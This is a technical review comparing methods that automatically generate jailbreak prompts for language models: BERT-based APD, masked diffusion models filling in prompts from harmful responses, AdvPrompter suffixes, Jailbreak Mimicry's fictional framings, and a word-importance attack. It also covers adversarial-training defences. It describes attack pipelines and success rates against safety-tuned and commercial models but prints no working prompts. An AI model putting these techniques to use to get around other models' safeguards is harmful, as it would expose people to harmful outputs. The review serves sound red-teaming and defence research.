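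The best evidence that the training helped is the table's last row, where an otherwise complete attack without "adversarial knowledge transfer" succeeded on only 2.1% of requests on GPT-4. If that term covers everything BERT learned from Llama, the training made a very large difference. An early version of the paper defines it that way, as the teacher's training plus the distillation, but then the row should resemble the one without distillation, which is 52 points higher. The row may instead describe a student that learned from an untrained Llama. On Vicuna, the attack still succeeded on 78.5% of requests without this component, so most of its success there came from something else.

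Templates are the obvious candidate, because removing the random choice among them caused the largest drop on Vicuna, almost 50 points, and the second-largest on GPT-4. In the paper's example of a successful rewrite, most of the original template remains with small changes, though one numbered rule is missing and one instruction now means the opposite. The researchers describe the omission as deliberate, but a mistake by BERT would explain it just as well.

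The paper's examples of failed rewrites contain strings of unrelated words and an unused placeholder from BERT's vocabulary. The researchers interpret these failures as creative changes that went too far. The failures seem more like what happens when a model fills many blanks without checking whether the words fit together, as in the "New Angeles" example.

### Retries and the missing control

A success rate after 100 attempts can't show how good a typical prompt is. APD scored about 63% on GPT-4 with HarmBench, and an attack with a 1% chance of success on each of 100 independent attempts would succeed on about the same share of requests. APD's prompts weren't necessarily that weak. In an early version of the paper, the success rate on Vicuna levelled off after about ten attempts, while the rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo rose more slowly.

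Retries also make the temperature result harder to interpret. After a failed attempt, APD changes the temperature and writes a new prompt, so fixing the temperature may reduce the variety of the retries as well as the quality of the distillation. The researchers attribute the 30-point drop on GPT-4 mainly to distillation, but this ablation can't separate the two effects. In the early version, greater variation in temperature generally led Llama 2 models to give fewer responses with refusal phrases, but also fewer that the judge counted as harmful.

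The most useful missing control is an ordinary BERT that was not distilled from Llama but rewrites the same templates, with the same masked positions, reinforcement learning and 100 attempts. The difference between its success rate and APD's would measure the teacher's contribution. Sending the unchanged templates 100 times would show how much any rewriting adds. Both tests should use new requests, because the published algorithms use one set of requests for all three training stages. If the test requests came from that set, APD had already searched during training for prompts that worked on them.

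No independent replication of APD appears to have been published, and the researchers' project page disagrees with their paper. On the page, Li, Zhang and colleagues name Llama 2 70B or GPT-4 as the teacher, while the paper uses a small Llama. The page gives an average success rate of 91.6%, with 89.2% on GPT-4 and 90.4% on Vicuna, and counts 500 requests in AdvBench and HarmBench together, although AdvBench alone has 520. It lists 1.8 seconds and 0.9 GB of memory per attack, while the paper lists 1.9 minutes and 11.68 MB. Anyone repeating the experiment would first need to find out which teacher and which test produced the published results.

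## Masked diffusion models and the link between prompt and response

APD's encoders changed some of the words in existing jailbreak templates. A masked diffusion model doesn't need a template, because it can start from a response and fill in a prompt that might have led to it. Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, reported very high success rates for prompts written this way, even on models trained specifically to resist attacks. In a later test, the same research group found far fewer successes under a stricter scoring rule.

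### Joint and conditional distributions

Suppose a set of quiz cards contains only four different question-and-answer pairs. The table gives each pair's share of the cards in two versions of the set.

| Question | Answer | Share in set A | Share in set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Where is the Louvre? | Paris | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Where is the Louvre? | France | 0.1 | 0.4 |
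| What is the capital of Italy? | Rome | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each column of shares is a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every pair. A conditional distribution gives the probability of one half of a pair given the other. If the question is about the Louvre, "Paris" and "France" each have a probability of 1/2 in both sets. The other two questions have only one answer each, so the probability of an answer given its question is the same in set A as in set B.

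The probability of a question given its answer differs between the two sets. In set A, 50% of the cards have the answer "Paris", and 40% have both that answer and the question about the capital, so that question has a probability of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 given "Paris". In set B its probability is only 0.2. Someone who had learned only how to answer the questions couldn't tell the two sets apart, so they couldn't work out which question was more likely to have led to "Paris".

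Bayes' rule shows what is missing. For a prompt x and a response y,

p(x | y) = p(y | x) × p(x) / p(y)

Here p(x) is how common the prompt is, and p(y) is the sum of p(y | x) × p(x) over every possible prompt.

An autoregressive model reads the prompt x first, so it gives p(y | x) directly as the product of the probabilities it predicts for the tokens of the response y. A model pretrained on whole texts also predicts the prompt's tokens, so it can calculate the joint probability of any given prompt and response. For such a model, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) make too strong a claim in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* when they say that autoregressive models don't explicitly represent p(x) and therefore don't represent the joint distribution.

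Generating a prompt from a response is harder. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ possible ten-token prompts, far too many to sum over to compute p(y), the probability of the response. An autoregressive model can still rank a short list of prompts for the same response, because p(y) is the same for all of them and cancels out, but another method has to generate the list.

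A masked diffusion model can write the prompts itself. It is trained to restore tokens hidden anywhere in a text, so it can fill in a missing beginning from a visible end. To get a question whose answer is "Paris", a user puts masks in front of the word, and the model fills them in over several rounds while "Paris" stays fixed. A perfect model that filled in one token at a time would sample questions from p(x | y). Real models only approximate this, partly because they often fill in several tokens at once.

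### Language model inversion

Language model inversion is the problem of recovering a prompt from a model's output. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) introduced it as a privacy problem. Many companies put hidden instructions before a user's text, and a model's next-token probabilities reveal a surprising amount about the preceding text. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) used the probabilities from several generation steps instead of one. In one test, this raised the share of hidden prompts recovered exactly from 17% to 60%.

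Some methods recover prompts from the text of the responses alone. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes recovering another user's prompt, where only one response is available, from recovering a company's hidden instructions, where someone can send many queries and collect the responses.

In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) instead used full access to the model to search for the input. Their method recovered natural text of up to 17 tokens from the model's raw output scores. Input length and vocabulary size affected the difficulty more than parameter count did. This makes sense because the number of possible prompts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length.

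All of these methods try to recover the prompt that somebody used. An adversarial prompt only has to produce the desired response, and many different prompts may do so. Recovery rates therefore don't show how well a method would find adversarial prompts. Lüdke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pfau and colleagues, who trained a language model to generate prompts from responses and used it to find adversarial prompts. Lüdke and colleagues know of no earlier method that obtained p(x | y) from a model of the joint distribution.

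### Results on robust models and GPT-5

Lüdke and colleagues posted their paper in November 2025 and have since revised it. The revised version uses the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which also supplies a target response for each request. LLaDA-MoE, a masked diffusion model without instruction tuning, generated 2,000 prompts per request to fit the target response. It had no access to the target models, and the researchers sent the same prompts to each of them. A request counted as a success if StrongREJECT scored at least one of the target model's 2,000 responses above 0.5 out of 1.

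The attack succeeded on every request against the ordinary version of Llama 3 8B, but so did Best-of-N. That method randomly changes characters in the original request, such as by shuffling letters within words or switching capitals. The more informative targets were three versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks.

| Defence | Diffusion model | GCG | Best-of-N |
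|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training (LAT) | 98% | 20% | 6% |
| Circuit Breakers | 100% | 8% | 77% |
| MixAT | 88% | 1% | 2% |

GCG did badly even though it had white-box access and optimized its prompts on each target separately. However, it is a weak baseline for Circuit Breakers, where random changes to the requests succeeded on 77% of them. When Lüdke and colleagues used the HarmBench judge instead, the diffusion model led Best-of-N on Circuit Breakers by only 91% to 85%. On MixAT, the diffusion model's success rate fell from 88% to 45%, though Best-of-N's was only 1%.

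The paper also reports that the diffusion model needed far less computation than GCG to reach the same success rate. This calculation includes writing the prompts but not running the target model on them. Because the attack needs up to 2,000 responses per request, running the target model could account for most of the total computation.

The researchers tested a commercial model, GPT-5, at its minimum reasoning setting, sending it 100 prompts per request. The diffusion model succeeded on 53% of requests, Best-of-N on 13%, and GCG, with prompts developed on Llama 3 8B, on 4%. With 100 requests, the 95% intervals are about 43% to 62% for the diffusion model and 8% to 21% for Best-of-N, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The result may not apply to GPT-5 with more reasoning. OpenAI has since released successors to GPT-5, and no comparable test on them appears to have been published.

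### A stricter re-test

One response out of 2,000 is enough for a success, so a judge that wrongly passed just 0.1% of failed responses could greatly inflate these rates. Best-of-N's low scores on LAT and MixAT show that many attempts alone don't produce a high rate. But plain refusals are easy to score, and the diffusion model's prompts may have drawn more of the vague or partial answers that judges get wrong than Best-of-N's did.

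The model also writes the whole prompt, so it can change the request itself. In one of the paper's examples, the generated prompt is a noticeably smaller request than the original.

In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with 512 prompts per request and the original LLaDA instead of LLaDA-MoE. They also found a bug in the first study's code for generating prompts, which its researchers have since fixed. The fix may partly explain why the original LLaDA's success rate on LAT rose from 91% in the first version of the paper to 96% in the revised version.

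The table gives their results on 60 of the JailbreakBench requests. The two pairs of columns differ only in the StrongREJECT score that a response had to exceed.

| Target | Diffusion model, above 0.5 | GCG, above 0.5 | Diffusion model, above 0.8 | GCG, above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 87% | 58% | 53% |
| LAT | 80% | 48% | 17% | 10% |
| Circuit Breakers | 83% | 7% | 32% | 0% |

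Most of the successes on the two robust models came from responses that scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Under the stricter rule, the diffusion model's lead over GCG on LAT is about four requests, which could easily be chance. Its lead on Circuit Breakers is larger, at 19 requests to none.

Human labels further reduced the share of requests with at least one harmful response from Circuit Breakers, from 36.7% to 11.7%. For the diffusion model's prompts, StrongREJECT had scored 65 responses above 0.8. One of the researchers read them all without knowing which attack or target had produced them. Circuit Breakers may be unusually hard to judge, because it often answers harmful prompts with incoherent text, and Limbach and colleagues found that two versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard gave high harmfulness scores to toxic gibberish. Only one person labeled the responses, but the labels suggest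 that the method's real success rate on this model is far below 100%.

The researchers chose GLM-5.3-Flash as a newer commercial target. It is a reasoning model that its provider runs behind a content filter. They had also considered models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant for this kind of testing. They left out Anthropic's models for similar reasons. With 128 prompts per request and the stricter rule, the diffusion model succeeded on 27.5% of requests and the best competing method on 22.5%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 40 requests, in which case the difference is two requests.

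Limbach and colleagues then trained LLaDA further, using the judge's scores to teach it which of its prompts had worked. The success rate on GLM-5.3-Flash rose to 85% after training against that model, and to 92.5% after training against the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. These rates also come from the judge, and training towards a judge can teach a generator to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the human check, the trained generator did clearly better than the untrained one even after a correction for false positives.

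The work of Lüdke, Hu and Limbach all comes from one group at the Technical University of Munich, and little other work exists to compare it with. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found only four published papers that used diffusion models to attack text models. They also conclude that such attacks have not yet been shown to work on the leading closed models.

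### What the theory assumes about overlap

Lüdke and colleagues explain their results with the formula for repeated independent attempts, treating each of N prompts as one attempt. They set the chance that a single attempt succeeds to the share of successful prompts among those that precede the target response in ordinary text. This requires the diffusion model, the target model and ordinary text to resemble one another. They measure resemblance by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Given the answer "Paris", the question about the capital has a probability of 0.8 in set A of the quiz cards and 0.2 in set B, so the distance between the two distributions of questions is 0.6.

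The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Given the target response, the diffusion model's distribution of prompts is within a distance ε₁ of the distribution in ordinary text.
- For every prompt, the target model's distribution of responses is within a distance ε₂ of the distribution in ordinary text.

Let τ be the average score a prompt needs to count as successful, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the target may differ from ordinary text by ε₂, the theorem counts only prompts that would average at least τ + ε₂ if ordinary text supplied the responses. If α′ is the share of such prompts, and it is at least ε₁, then

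chance of at least one success ≥ 1 − (1 − (α′ − ε₁))^N

With α′ = 5% and ε₁ = 3%, for example, 100 prompts have at least an 86.7% chance of including a success. If ε₁ is also 5%, this lower bound is zero.

The second assumption fits safety-tuned models poorly, because safety tuning is meant to make a model respond differently from ordinary text. Suppose the question "How does the film end?" gets an answer 95% of the time in ordinary text but 1% of the time from the film site's chatbot, which refuses to give away endings. The distance ε₂ is then at least 0.94. If the required score is 0.5, a prompt would have to average at least 1.44 in ordinary text, which is impossible because the maximum score is 1. Since the assumption covers every prompt, one question that the chatbot reliably refuses is enough to keep the guarantee from applying to any prompt.

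Lüdke and colleagues acknowledge that safety-tuned models are deliberately trained to depart from ordinary text. They reply that the tuning shrinks the set of successful prompts without emptying it, and that the success rate after N attempts shows how much of the set is left. That is a fair reading of the experiments, but the evidence for the overlap then comes from the tests, not the theorem. The judge's mistakes also affect the estimate. The generator in the main tests chose the most probable words instead of drawing them at random, so its prompts weren't the independent samples described in the theorem.

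The paper's second piece of evidence is that prompts taken from later in the filling process drew more harmful responses from Llama than unfinished ones. This would fit the idea that the diffusion model moves towards prompts that work on other models. However, the graph includes only successful attacks, whose final scores had to be high, so some of the rise comes from this selection.

If the overlap exists, it would help explain why the prompts transfer. Hu and colleagues distinguish data-specific prompts, which are likely to precede a harmful response in ordinary text, from model-specific prompts, which exploit a peculiarity of one model. Data-specific prompts should work on many models trained on similar text. GCG's prompts seem to be mostly model-specific. In the tests by Lüdke and colleagues, GCG prompts developed on Llama 3 8B succeeded on 70% of requests to that model, but on 7% with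 Circuit Breakers and none with LAT or MixAT.

The distinction is plausible but incomplete. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the success rates of jailbreak prompts were almost as similar between models pretrained on different data as between separate runs on the same data. All the models therefore shared many weaknesses, as the theory predicts, but training on the same data made them only slightly more similar.

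### Instruction tuning and pretraining data

If a generator works because it has learned how prompts and responses are related, training that weakens this knowledge should make it worse. Lüdke and colleagues report that instruction-tuned diffusion models did poorly at writing adversarial prompts, so the researchers used models without this tuning. Their explanation is that instruction tuning teaches a model to predict responses from prompts, at the expense of predicting prompts from responses.

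The paper gives no figures for this comparison, but Fujinuma and Sakaguchi's tests on harmless text support the explanation. LLaDA became much better at filling in prompts after further training with masks in the prompts, so the ability may be suppressed rather than lost. An instruction-tuned model might also avoid harmful text because of the examples it was tuned on, and a test would have to separate that effect from the effect of prediction direction.

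Lüdke and colleagues also compared three generators trained on different amounts of text:

| Generator | Training tokens | LAT | Circuit Breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 580 billion | 3% | 39% | 5% |
| LLaDA | 2.3 trillion | 96% | 98% | 80% |
| LLaDA-MoE | 20 trillion | 98% | 100% | 88% |

The researchers conclude that success on the hardest targets rises steadily with the amount of pretraining. The order of the results fits, but there are only three models, and they differ in other ways. Dream began as an autoregressive model and only later learned to fill in masks, which the researchers give as a second reason for its poor results. The other two models are versions of LLaDA with different designs. The one trained on almost nine times as much text scored 2, 2 and 8 points higher. Even the largest gain has a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 18 points if the two sets of results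 are treated as independent. More pretraining data probably helps, but this table can't show by how much.

### Why BERT-sized encoders are different

BERT and LLaDA both learned to restore masked words, but only LLaDA's training included texts that were mostly blanks. Writing a whole prompt to fit a response means starting from such a text, so results for one model may not apply to the other.

BERT also had much less opportunity than LLaDA to learn which prompts lead to which responses. The books and Wikipedia articles it was trained on contain few instructions followed by replies. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 700 times as much text.

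BERT and LLaDA also differ mathematically. The theory relies on a joint distribution, and BERT's predictions may not be consistent with any single one. LLaDA's predictions aren't guaranteed to be fully consistent either, but its training pushes them towards consistency.

APD and CCJA avoided these problems by using their masked language models only to revise existing text. Their success rates therefore don't show that an encoder can infer a prompt from a response. Dream's results give little reason to expect that one can, since Dream has about 20 times as many parameters as the larger BERT and succeeded on only 3% of requests with LAT and 5% with MixAT.

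## Comparison with left-to-right generation

Many generators of adversarial prompts are autoregressive models, like the chatbots they attack. Published tests don't show whether autoregressive models write better prompts than masked models, because no test changes only the direction of prediction. The closest one replaced BERT with a Llama 2 chat model in the same attack. Prompts made with BERT drew far fewer refusals, but the responses to them were only slightly more harmful on average.

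### AdvPrompter

In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 to add a short suffix to a harmful request without changing the request's own words. With the film site's chatbot, the trained model might add a reason for asking after "How does the film end?"

Training alternates between two steps. The first builds suffixes that are better than the generator's current ones by choosing each next token from the generator's suggestions, favouring tokens that make the target more likely to start a compliant answer and that keep the text readable. The second trains the generator on the improved suffixes. Training requires the target's token probabilities but not its weights, a level of access between white-box and black-box. The trained generator can also attack models that reveal only their replies.

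Training the generator took about 16 hours on two data-centre processors for targets with 7 billion parameters. The trained generator writes a suffix in one or two seconds, whereas GCG takes about 20 minutes per request.

The table shows results on 104 AdvBench requests that the generator had not seen in training. A response counted as a success if it contained no refusal phrase. In each attempt, GCG used one suffix for all requests, and it used a different suffix for each further attempt.

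| Target | AdvPrompter, 1 attempt | GCG, 1 attempt | AdvPrompter, 10 attempts | GCG, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 33.4% | 36.7% | 87.5% | 82.7% |
| Vicuna 13B | 19.5% | 29.4% | 67.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 1.0% | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.3% | 46.2% | 96.1% | 99.0% |
| Falcon 7B | 78.8% | 58.5% | 98.1% | 90.2% |
| Pythia 12B | 80.3% | 96.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

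With ten attempts, AdvPrompter beat GCG on three targets, tied on one and lost on two. Llama 2 was by far the hardest target. A version of AdvPrompter first trained on suffixes developed against Vicuna 13B reached 46.1% on Llama 2 with ten attempts.

Paulus and colleagues also scored some responses with StrongREJECT and report that the attacks ranked in the same order. Their table contradicts this in one case. With one attempt on Mistral, AdvPrompter led GCG 54.3% to 46.2% when judged by refusal phrases, but trailed it 35.1% to 41.4% under StrongREJECT.

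AdvPrompter's clearest advantage over GCG is fluency. In attacks on Vicuna 7B, its suffixes had an average perplexity of 12.0, against more than 90,000 for GCG's. The perplexities were calculated with the base version of Llama 2, which was also AdvPrompter's starting point. This favours AdvPrompter, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

### Jailbreak Mimicry

*Jailbreak Mimicry* (Ntais, 2025) trained a generator to replace the whole prompt. The generator places a harmful request in a fictional or professional setting, such as a screenplay or a game design document. It is the base version of Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 529 pairs of a request and a successful rewrite.

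Of these requests, 320 came from AdvBench and 209 were new. Ntais wrote the first rewrites by hand, tested them on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and revised those that failed. The rewrites averaged 127 tokens, compared with 23 for the original requests.

The test used the other 200 AdvBench requests, with a single generated prompt for each:

| Target | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
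| gpt-oss-20b | 81.0% | 75.0% to 85.8% |
| Llama 3 | 79.5% | 73.2% to 84.7% |
| GPT-4 | 66.5% | 59.7% to 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0% | 26.9% to 39.8% |

All four targets are now old, but these are high success rates for one attempt. On gpt-oss-20b, the original requests succeeded 1.5% of the time, and rewrites by a Llama 3 8B model without special training succeeded 12.0% of the time. The paper also gives 45.2% for prompts written by human experts, supposedly on the same 200 requests. But 90 successes out of 200 would be 45.0% and 91 would be 45.5%, so that figure must come from a different test or an average.

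The test requests may not have been very new to the generator either. AdvBench contains many near-duplicates, as Souly and colleagues found, and the paper doesn't mention removing them before dividing the set. The rate for Llama 3 also includes responses that a safety filter deleted after the model wrote them. Ntais counted these because a user could copy the text before it disappeared. Counting them is reasonable for testing the model, but it overstates how often the complete system failed.

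According to the paper's abstract, the chatbot Claude Sonnet 4 scored the responses and people checked them. The method section instead describes people scoring the responses first and using Claude for the roughly 15% of cases where they were unsure or disagreed.

### Does refusal training spoil a generator?

Ntais first tried to train Llama 3 8B as the generator and reports that this failed completely. He says the model's safety training stopped it from learning adversarial patterns. If that is right, BERT has an advantage because it was never trained to refuse.

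The evidence for this explanation is thin. Ntais gives no figures for the failed attempt, and poor training settings could also have caused the failure. The failure is surprising because Ntais had 529 training examples, and Paulus and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which 10 to 100 were enough to weaken a model's refusals.

An experiment by Lüdke and colleagues provides better evidence that refusals hinder a generator. They had two versions of Llama 3 8B paraphrase each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests 2,000 times, the same number of prompts as their diffusion model wrote. One version was the ordinary chat model, and the other had been trained not to refuse.

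| Generator | LAT | Circuit Breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary chat version | 34% | 28% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals removed | 59% | 41% | 20% |
| LLaDA-MoE, filling in a prompt from a response | 98% | 100% | 88% |

The ordinary version refused to paraphrase many of the requests, which helps explain its lower scores. The two versions may differ in other ways, since removing the refusals took further training.

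Left-to-right generators can also be built without refusal training, however. AdvPrompter and Jailbreak Mimicry both started from base models, which had no safety training. Like an encoder, a base autoregressive model avoids the refusals of a chat model, and it can also write long text. Models without safety training can still write some refusals, because ordinary text contains examples of them. When Lüdke and colleagues fixed the opening words of a prompt and had their base diffusion model write the rest, it sometimes wrote a refusal straight after the opening.

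### Paraphrasing compared with diffusion

The large gap between LLaDA-MoE and the paraphrasers in the table is weaker evidence for masked models than it seems, because the diffusion model received a sample harmful response while the paraphrasers received only the request. A fairer comparison would use an autoregressive model that also receives the response, such as the reversed language model that Pfau and colleagues trained in 2023.

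Lüdke and colleagues also told the paraphrasers, but not the diffusion model, to keep the goal of the request the same, so some of the diffusion model's successes may have been on easier requests. The re-test by Limbach and colleagues showed that the diffusion model's success rates also depend heavily on the scoring cut-off.

The paraphrasers succeeded more often than Best-of-N's random character changes on LAT (59% against 6%) and MixAT (20% against 2%), but less often on Circuit Breakers (41% against 77%). Fluent rewording therefore explains part of the diffusion model's success on LAT and MixAT. It is unclear how much of the rest comes from what the diffusion model learned about prompts and responses.

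### Changing the source model within one attack

The closest thing to a like-for-like test is in an appendix to Lin's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, which includes the BERT-based attack by Lin and colleagues. Lin ran the attack with three source models (the source model is the one that guides the edits).

The attack first estimates how much each word reveals about the request's intent. It adds a short sentence about the intent that ends in a blank, deletes the request's words one at a time, and measures how much the source model's prediction for the blank changes. In one example, the most revealing of five words had 37% of the total importance in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, while each word had between 19% and 22% in the base version. The attack then replaces words to spread the importance more evenly,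 which is meant to keep the target from recognising the intent.

| Source model | Responses without a refusal phrase | Average harmfulness, 1 to 5 | Harmfulness of unrefused responses, if refusals scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, larger version | 83.8% | 2.15 | 2.37 |
| BERT, smaller version | 87.7% | 1.92 | 2.05 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.3% | 1.86 | 2.68 |

The first two results columns come from the thesis, and the last is calculated from them. If the test used all 520 AdvBench requests, a gap of more than 30 points in refusals is far too large to be chance. The harmfulness scores are much closer. A score of 2 means a warning or general information without objectionable content, so the average response was fairly harmless whichever model guided the edits.

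The last column, which estimates the average harmfulness of responses that weren't refusals, reverses the order of the two families. The estimate depends on the harmfulness average covering every request and each refusal scoring 1. For the smaller BERT, 12.3% of responses were refusals, so the rest must have averaged (1.92 − 0.123) / 0.877, or about 2.05. The same calculation gives 2.68 for Llama 2. When Llama 2's edits worked, the answers may therefore have been more harmful, although BERT's edits got answers more often.

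One reason could be that BERT's edits more often removed the harmful request. In one example that the thesis presents as a success, the original request was for ways to hurt people, but the response to the edited version lists ways people get hurt, including traffic accidents and defective products.

Lin attributes Llama 2's lower success rate to architecture, arguing that masked models are better suited to judging the intent behind individual words. But the design of the attack may favour BERT for several reasons:

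- The attack replaces words inside a sentence, which is close to BERT's training task. If Llama 2 suggests a replacement from the preceding words alone, the suggestion may not fit the words that follow.
- The larger BERT was the attack's standard source model, and Lin's comparison of different test sentences gives the same figures as the BERT row. The chosen sentence therefore seems to be the one that worked best with BERT.
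- Llama 2 Chat had safety training and BERT did not, so the test changed more than the direction of prediction.

The base version of Llama 2 is the obvious control for the last point. But the attack works by evening out the importance of words, and the base version already treated them almost equally in the example, so there might be very little to even out.

The position of the blank is a smaller problem. An autoregressive model can fill a blank only at the end of the text, but the standard sentence works for both kinds of model. Lin also tested a sentence with a word after the blank, which only a masked model can use properly, and the success rate fell from 83.8% to 77.5%.

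The table doesn't name the target model. The table's success rates are lower than those on any of the six targets in the attack's main tests, so the target or the settings must have been different. The result needs repeating on a named target, with human labels for the responses.

### What each architecture allows

Some differences follow from how the models work, whether or not anyone has tested them on adversarial prompts.

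| Property | Encoder such as BERT | Masked diffusion model | Autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing earlier words | Can replace any word and keep the rest | Can replace any passage after masking it again | Has to write the text again |
| Length | One token per blank | Usually limited by the number of blanks | Can stop at any point |
| Long passages | Has little training on mostly blank text | Has training on every level of masking | Has training on long text |
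| Written instructions | Cannot follow them | Can follow them after instruction tuning | Can follow them after instruction tuning |
| Parameters in the tests | 12 to 355 million | 7 to 8 billion | Mostly 1 to 8 billion |

The ability to change earlier words matters less than it might seem. An autoregressive model can't change earlier words while generating a prompt, but it can revise the prompt once it is finished. In PAIR, for example, a chat model revises a prompt in response to the target's replies. An encoder's edits take less compute and leave the other words unchanged. Nobody appears to have tested whether that precision produces better adversarial prompts when both methods get the same number of attempts.

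Fixed length limits what an encoder can generate. The rewrites that trained Jailbreak Mimicry's generator were over five times as long as the original requests, and BERT could produce a prompt that long only if someone supplied a template or a long row of blanks. However, Lin and colleagues argue that long additions often depend too closely on the model used to develop them. In their example, a GCG suffix accounted for 63% of the importance on Llama 2 7B but only 35% on the 13B version. Swapping the suffix's two halves also reduced its share on the 7B model to 40%.

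That argument fits GCG better than it fits fluent text. Jailbreak Mimicry's long prompts worked almost as well on Llama 3 as on gpt-oss-20b, the model Ntais used to select the training examples.

Encoders should do worst at long-range coherence, and the strings of unrelated words in APD's failed rewrites are consistent with this. But a coherent addition can also change the request. In one of AdvPrompter's false successes, the suffix turned a request for help with bullying people online into a request for help with recognising online bullying. The prompt still contained all the original words, but the target responded to the new purpose.

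Autoregressive models have a clearer advantage in following instructions. A tester can tell a chat model to keep the goal of a request and change only its style, although the model may refuse. With an encoder, the tester has to enforce the same rule by choosing which words to mask and filtering the results. Lüdke and colleagues found that when the diffusion model had to keep a fixed opening for the request, its prompts were less varied and less successful.

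### Feedback and variety

Both masked and left-to-right attacks can use feedback from the target model. Lin found that PAIR, with its recommended settings, avoided a refusal phrase on 85.6% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 97.7% for the BERT-based attack. On Llama 2 13B, the rates were 56.2% for PAIR and 100% for the BERT-based attack, with averages of 8.4 and 2.9 queries per request. These results favour the masked model, but they compare two complete attacks that also choose edits differently, and the absence of a refusal phrase is a lenient measure of success.

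The BERT-based attack also depends on retries. When Lin allowed it only one query per request on Llama 2 13B, its success rate fell to 72.7% according to the thesis's table, or around 30% according to its text. Jailbreak Mimicry's rates of up to 81.0% also came from one prompt per request, but on different targets and with a stricter judge.

More feedback doesn't always help a generator. Paulus and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning didn't produce an effective generator for AdvPrompter, so they trained on improved suffixes instead. Lüdke and colleagues used the target model's probabilities to steer their diffusion model as it filled in each prompt, but this did no better than generating more prompts without steering for the same amount of computation.

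How much retries help depends on how varied the suffixes are. AdvPrompter's success rate on Vicuna 7B was 33.4% with one attempt and 87.5% with ten. If the attempts had been independent and every request equally hard, the rate with ten would have been 98.3%, so some requests were harder than others or the suffixes tended to fail together. Even an untrained Llama 2 did better with more attempts, which suggests that variety helps by itself.

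Masked models may have an advantage in variety. BERT's free text was more varied than GPT's in Wang and Cho's test, and Lüdke and colleagues found that their diffusion model's prompts were the most varied of the attacks they compared. They measured variety by the similarity of sentence vectors, so prompts that had drifted away from the request would also appear more varied.

### Cost per successful prompt

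A fair cost figure includes training as well as the prompts that fail:

cost per success = (cost of training + cost of all attempts) / number of requests that succeed

Training AdvPrompter against Vicuna 7B took about 972 minutes. Writing ten suffixes for each of 104 requests, at 1.5 seconds per suffix, added 26 minutes. The attack worked on 91 requests (87.5%), so the total time averaged about 11 minutes per success. GCG needed nearly six hours to develop each of its reusable suffixes.

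| Time per successful request, Vicuna 7B | 1 attempt per request | 10 attempts per request |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 28 minutes | 11 minutes |
| GCG with reusable suffixes | 9 minutes | 39 minutes |

AdvPrompter is therefore faster only when the tester wants many different attempts. These figures are rough because they leave out the target's responses and assume that both attacks used similar hardware. They also depend heavily on the target. On Llama 2 7B, AdvPrompter succeeded on 7.7% of requests with ten attempts, and each success took about two hours. Testing more requests would reduce the time per success, because the training happens only once.

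Jailbreak Mimicry needed only about 1.2 prompts per success on gpt-oss-20b and 3 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of the effort was probably human, since someone had to write and check the training examples.

The attack by Lin and colleagues uses the smaller BERT without further training. This model has about one-sixtieth as many parameters as these 7-billion-parameter generators, so it takes much less compute to run, but no published figures allow a direct comparison of cost per successful attack. For example, APD's 1.9 minutes per attack includes the target's responses, while AdvPrompter's one or two seconds covers only writing the prompt. If the target is a large commercial model, its responses may cost far more than the prompts, so a small generator that needs many extra attempts could be more expensive overall.

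## Defences: training, detection and release decisions

Developers can train a model to refuse the prompts that a generator produces, as Hu and colleagues did with prompts from LLaDA. They can also leave the target model unchanged and check or reword prompts before they reach it. All these defences have drawbacks, and they often stop the model from answering some harmless requests.

### Distributional Adversarial Training

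Adversarial training usually relies on a fixed set of prompts, so a model may learn to refuse those and still answer the same request in the past tense or another language. To cover more wordings, Hu and colleagues developed Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which has four steps:

1. Take a response that complies with a harmful request, and have the base version of LLaDA fill in 1,000 prompts that might have led to it.
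2. Send these prompts to the target model, score its responses with StrongREJECT and keep the 16 prompts that worked best.
3. For each prompt, find the change to the target's internal representation of it that makes a harmful response most likely.
4. Train the target to refuse despite that change, while keeping its behaviour on ordinary prompts close to what it was.

Step 3 works on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. Adjusting these numbers gradually is much faster than searching for new words, and the result needn't correspond to any real word.

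For a prompt x, a harmful response y, a refusal r and a change δ to the embeddings,

adversarial loss = log p(y | x + δ) − log p(r | x + δ)

The program first looks for the δ that makes this loss as large as possible, then adjusts the model to make the loss smaller. The full loss is

DAT loss = average of [largest adversarial loss over δ] + λ × KL(p₀‖p)

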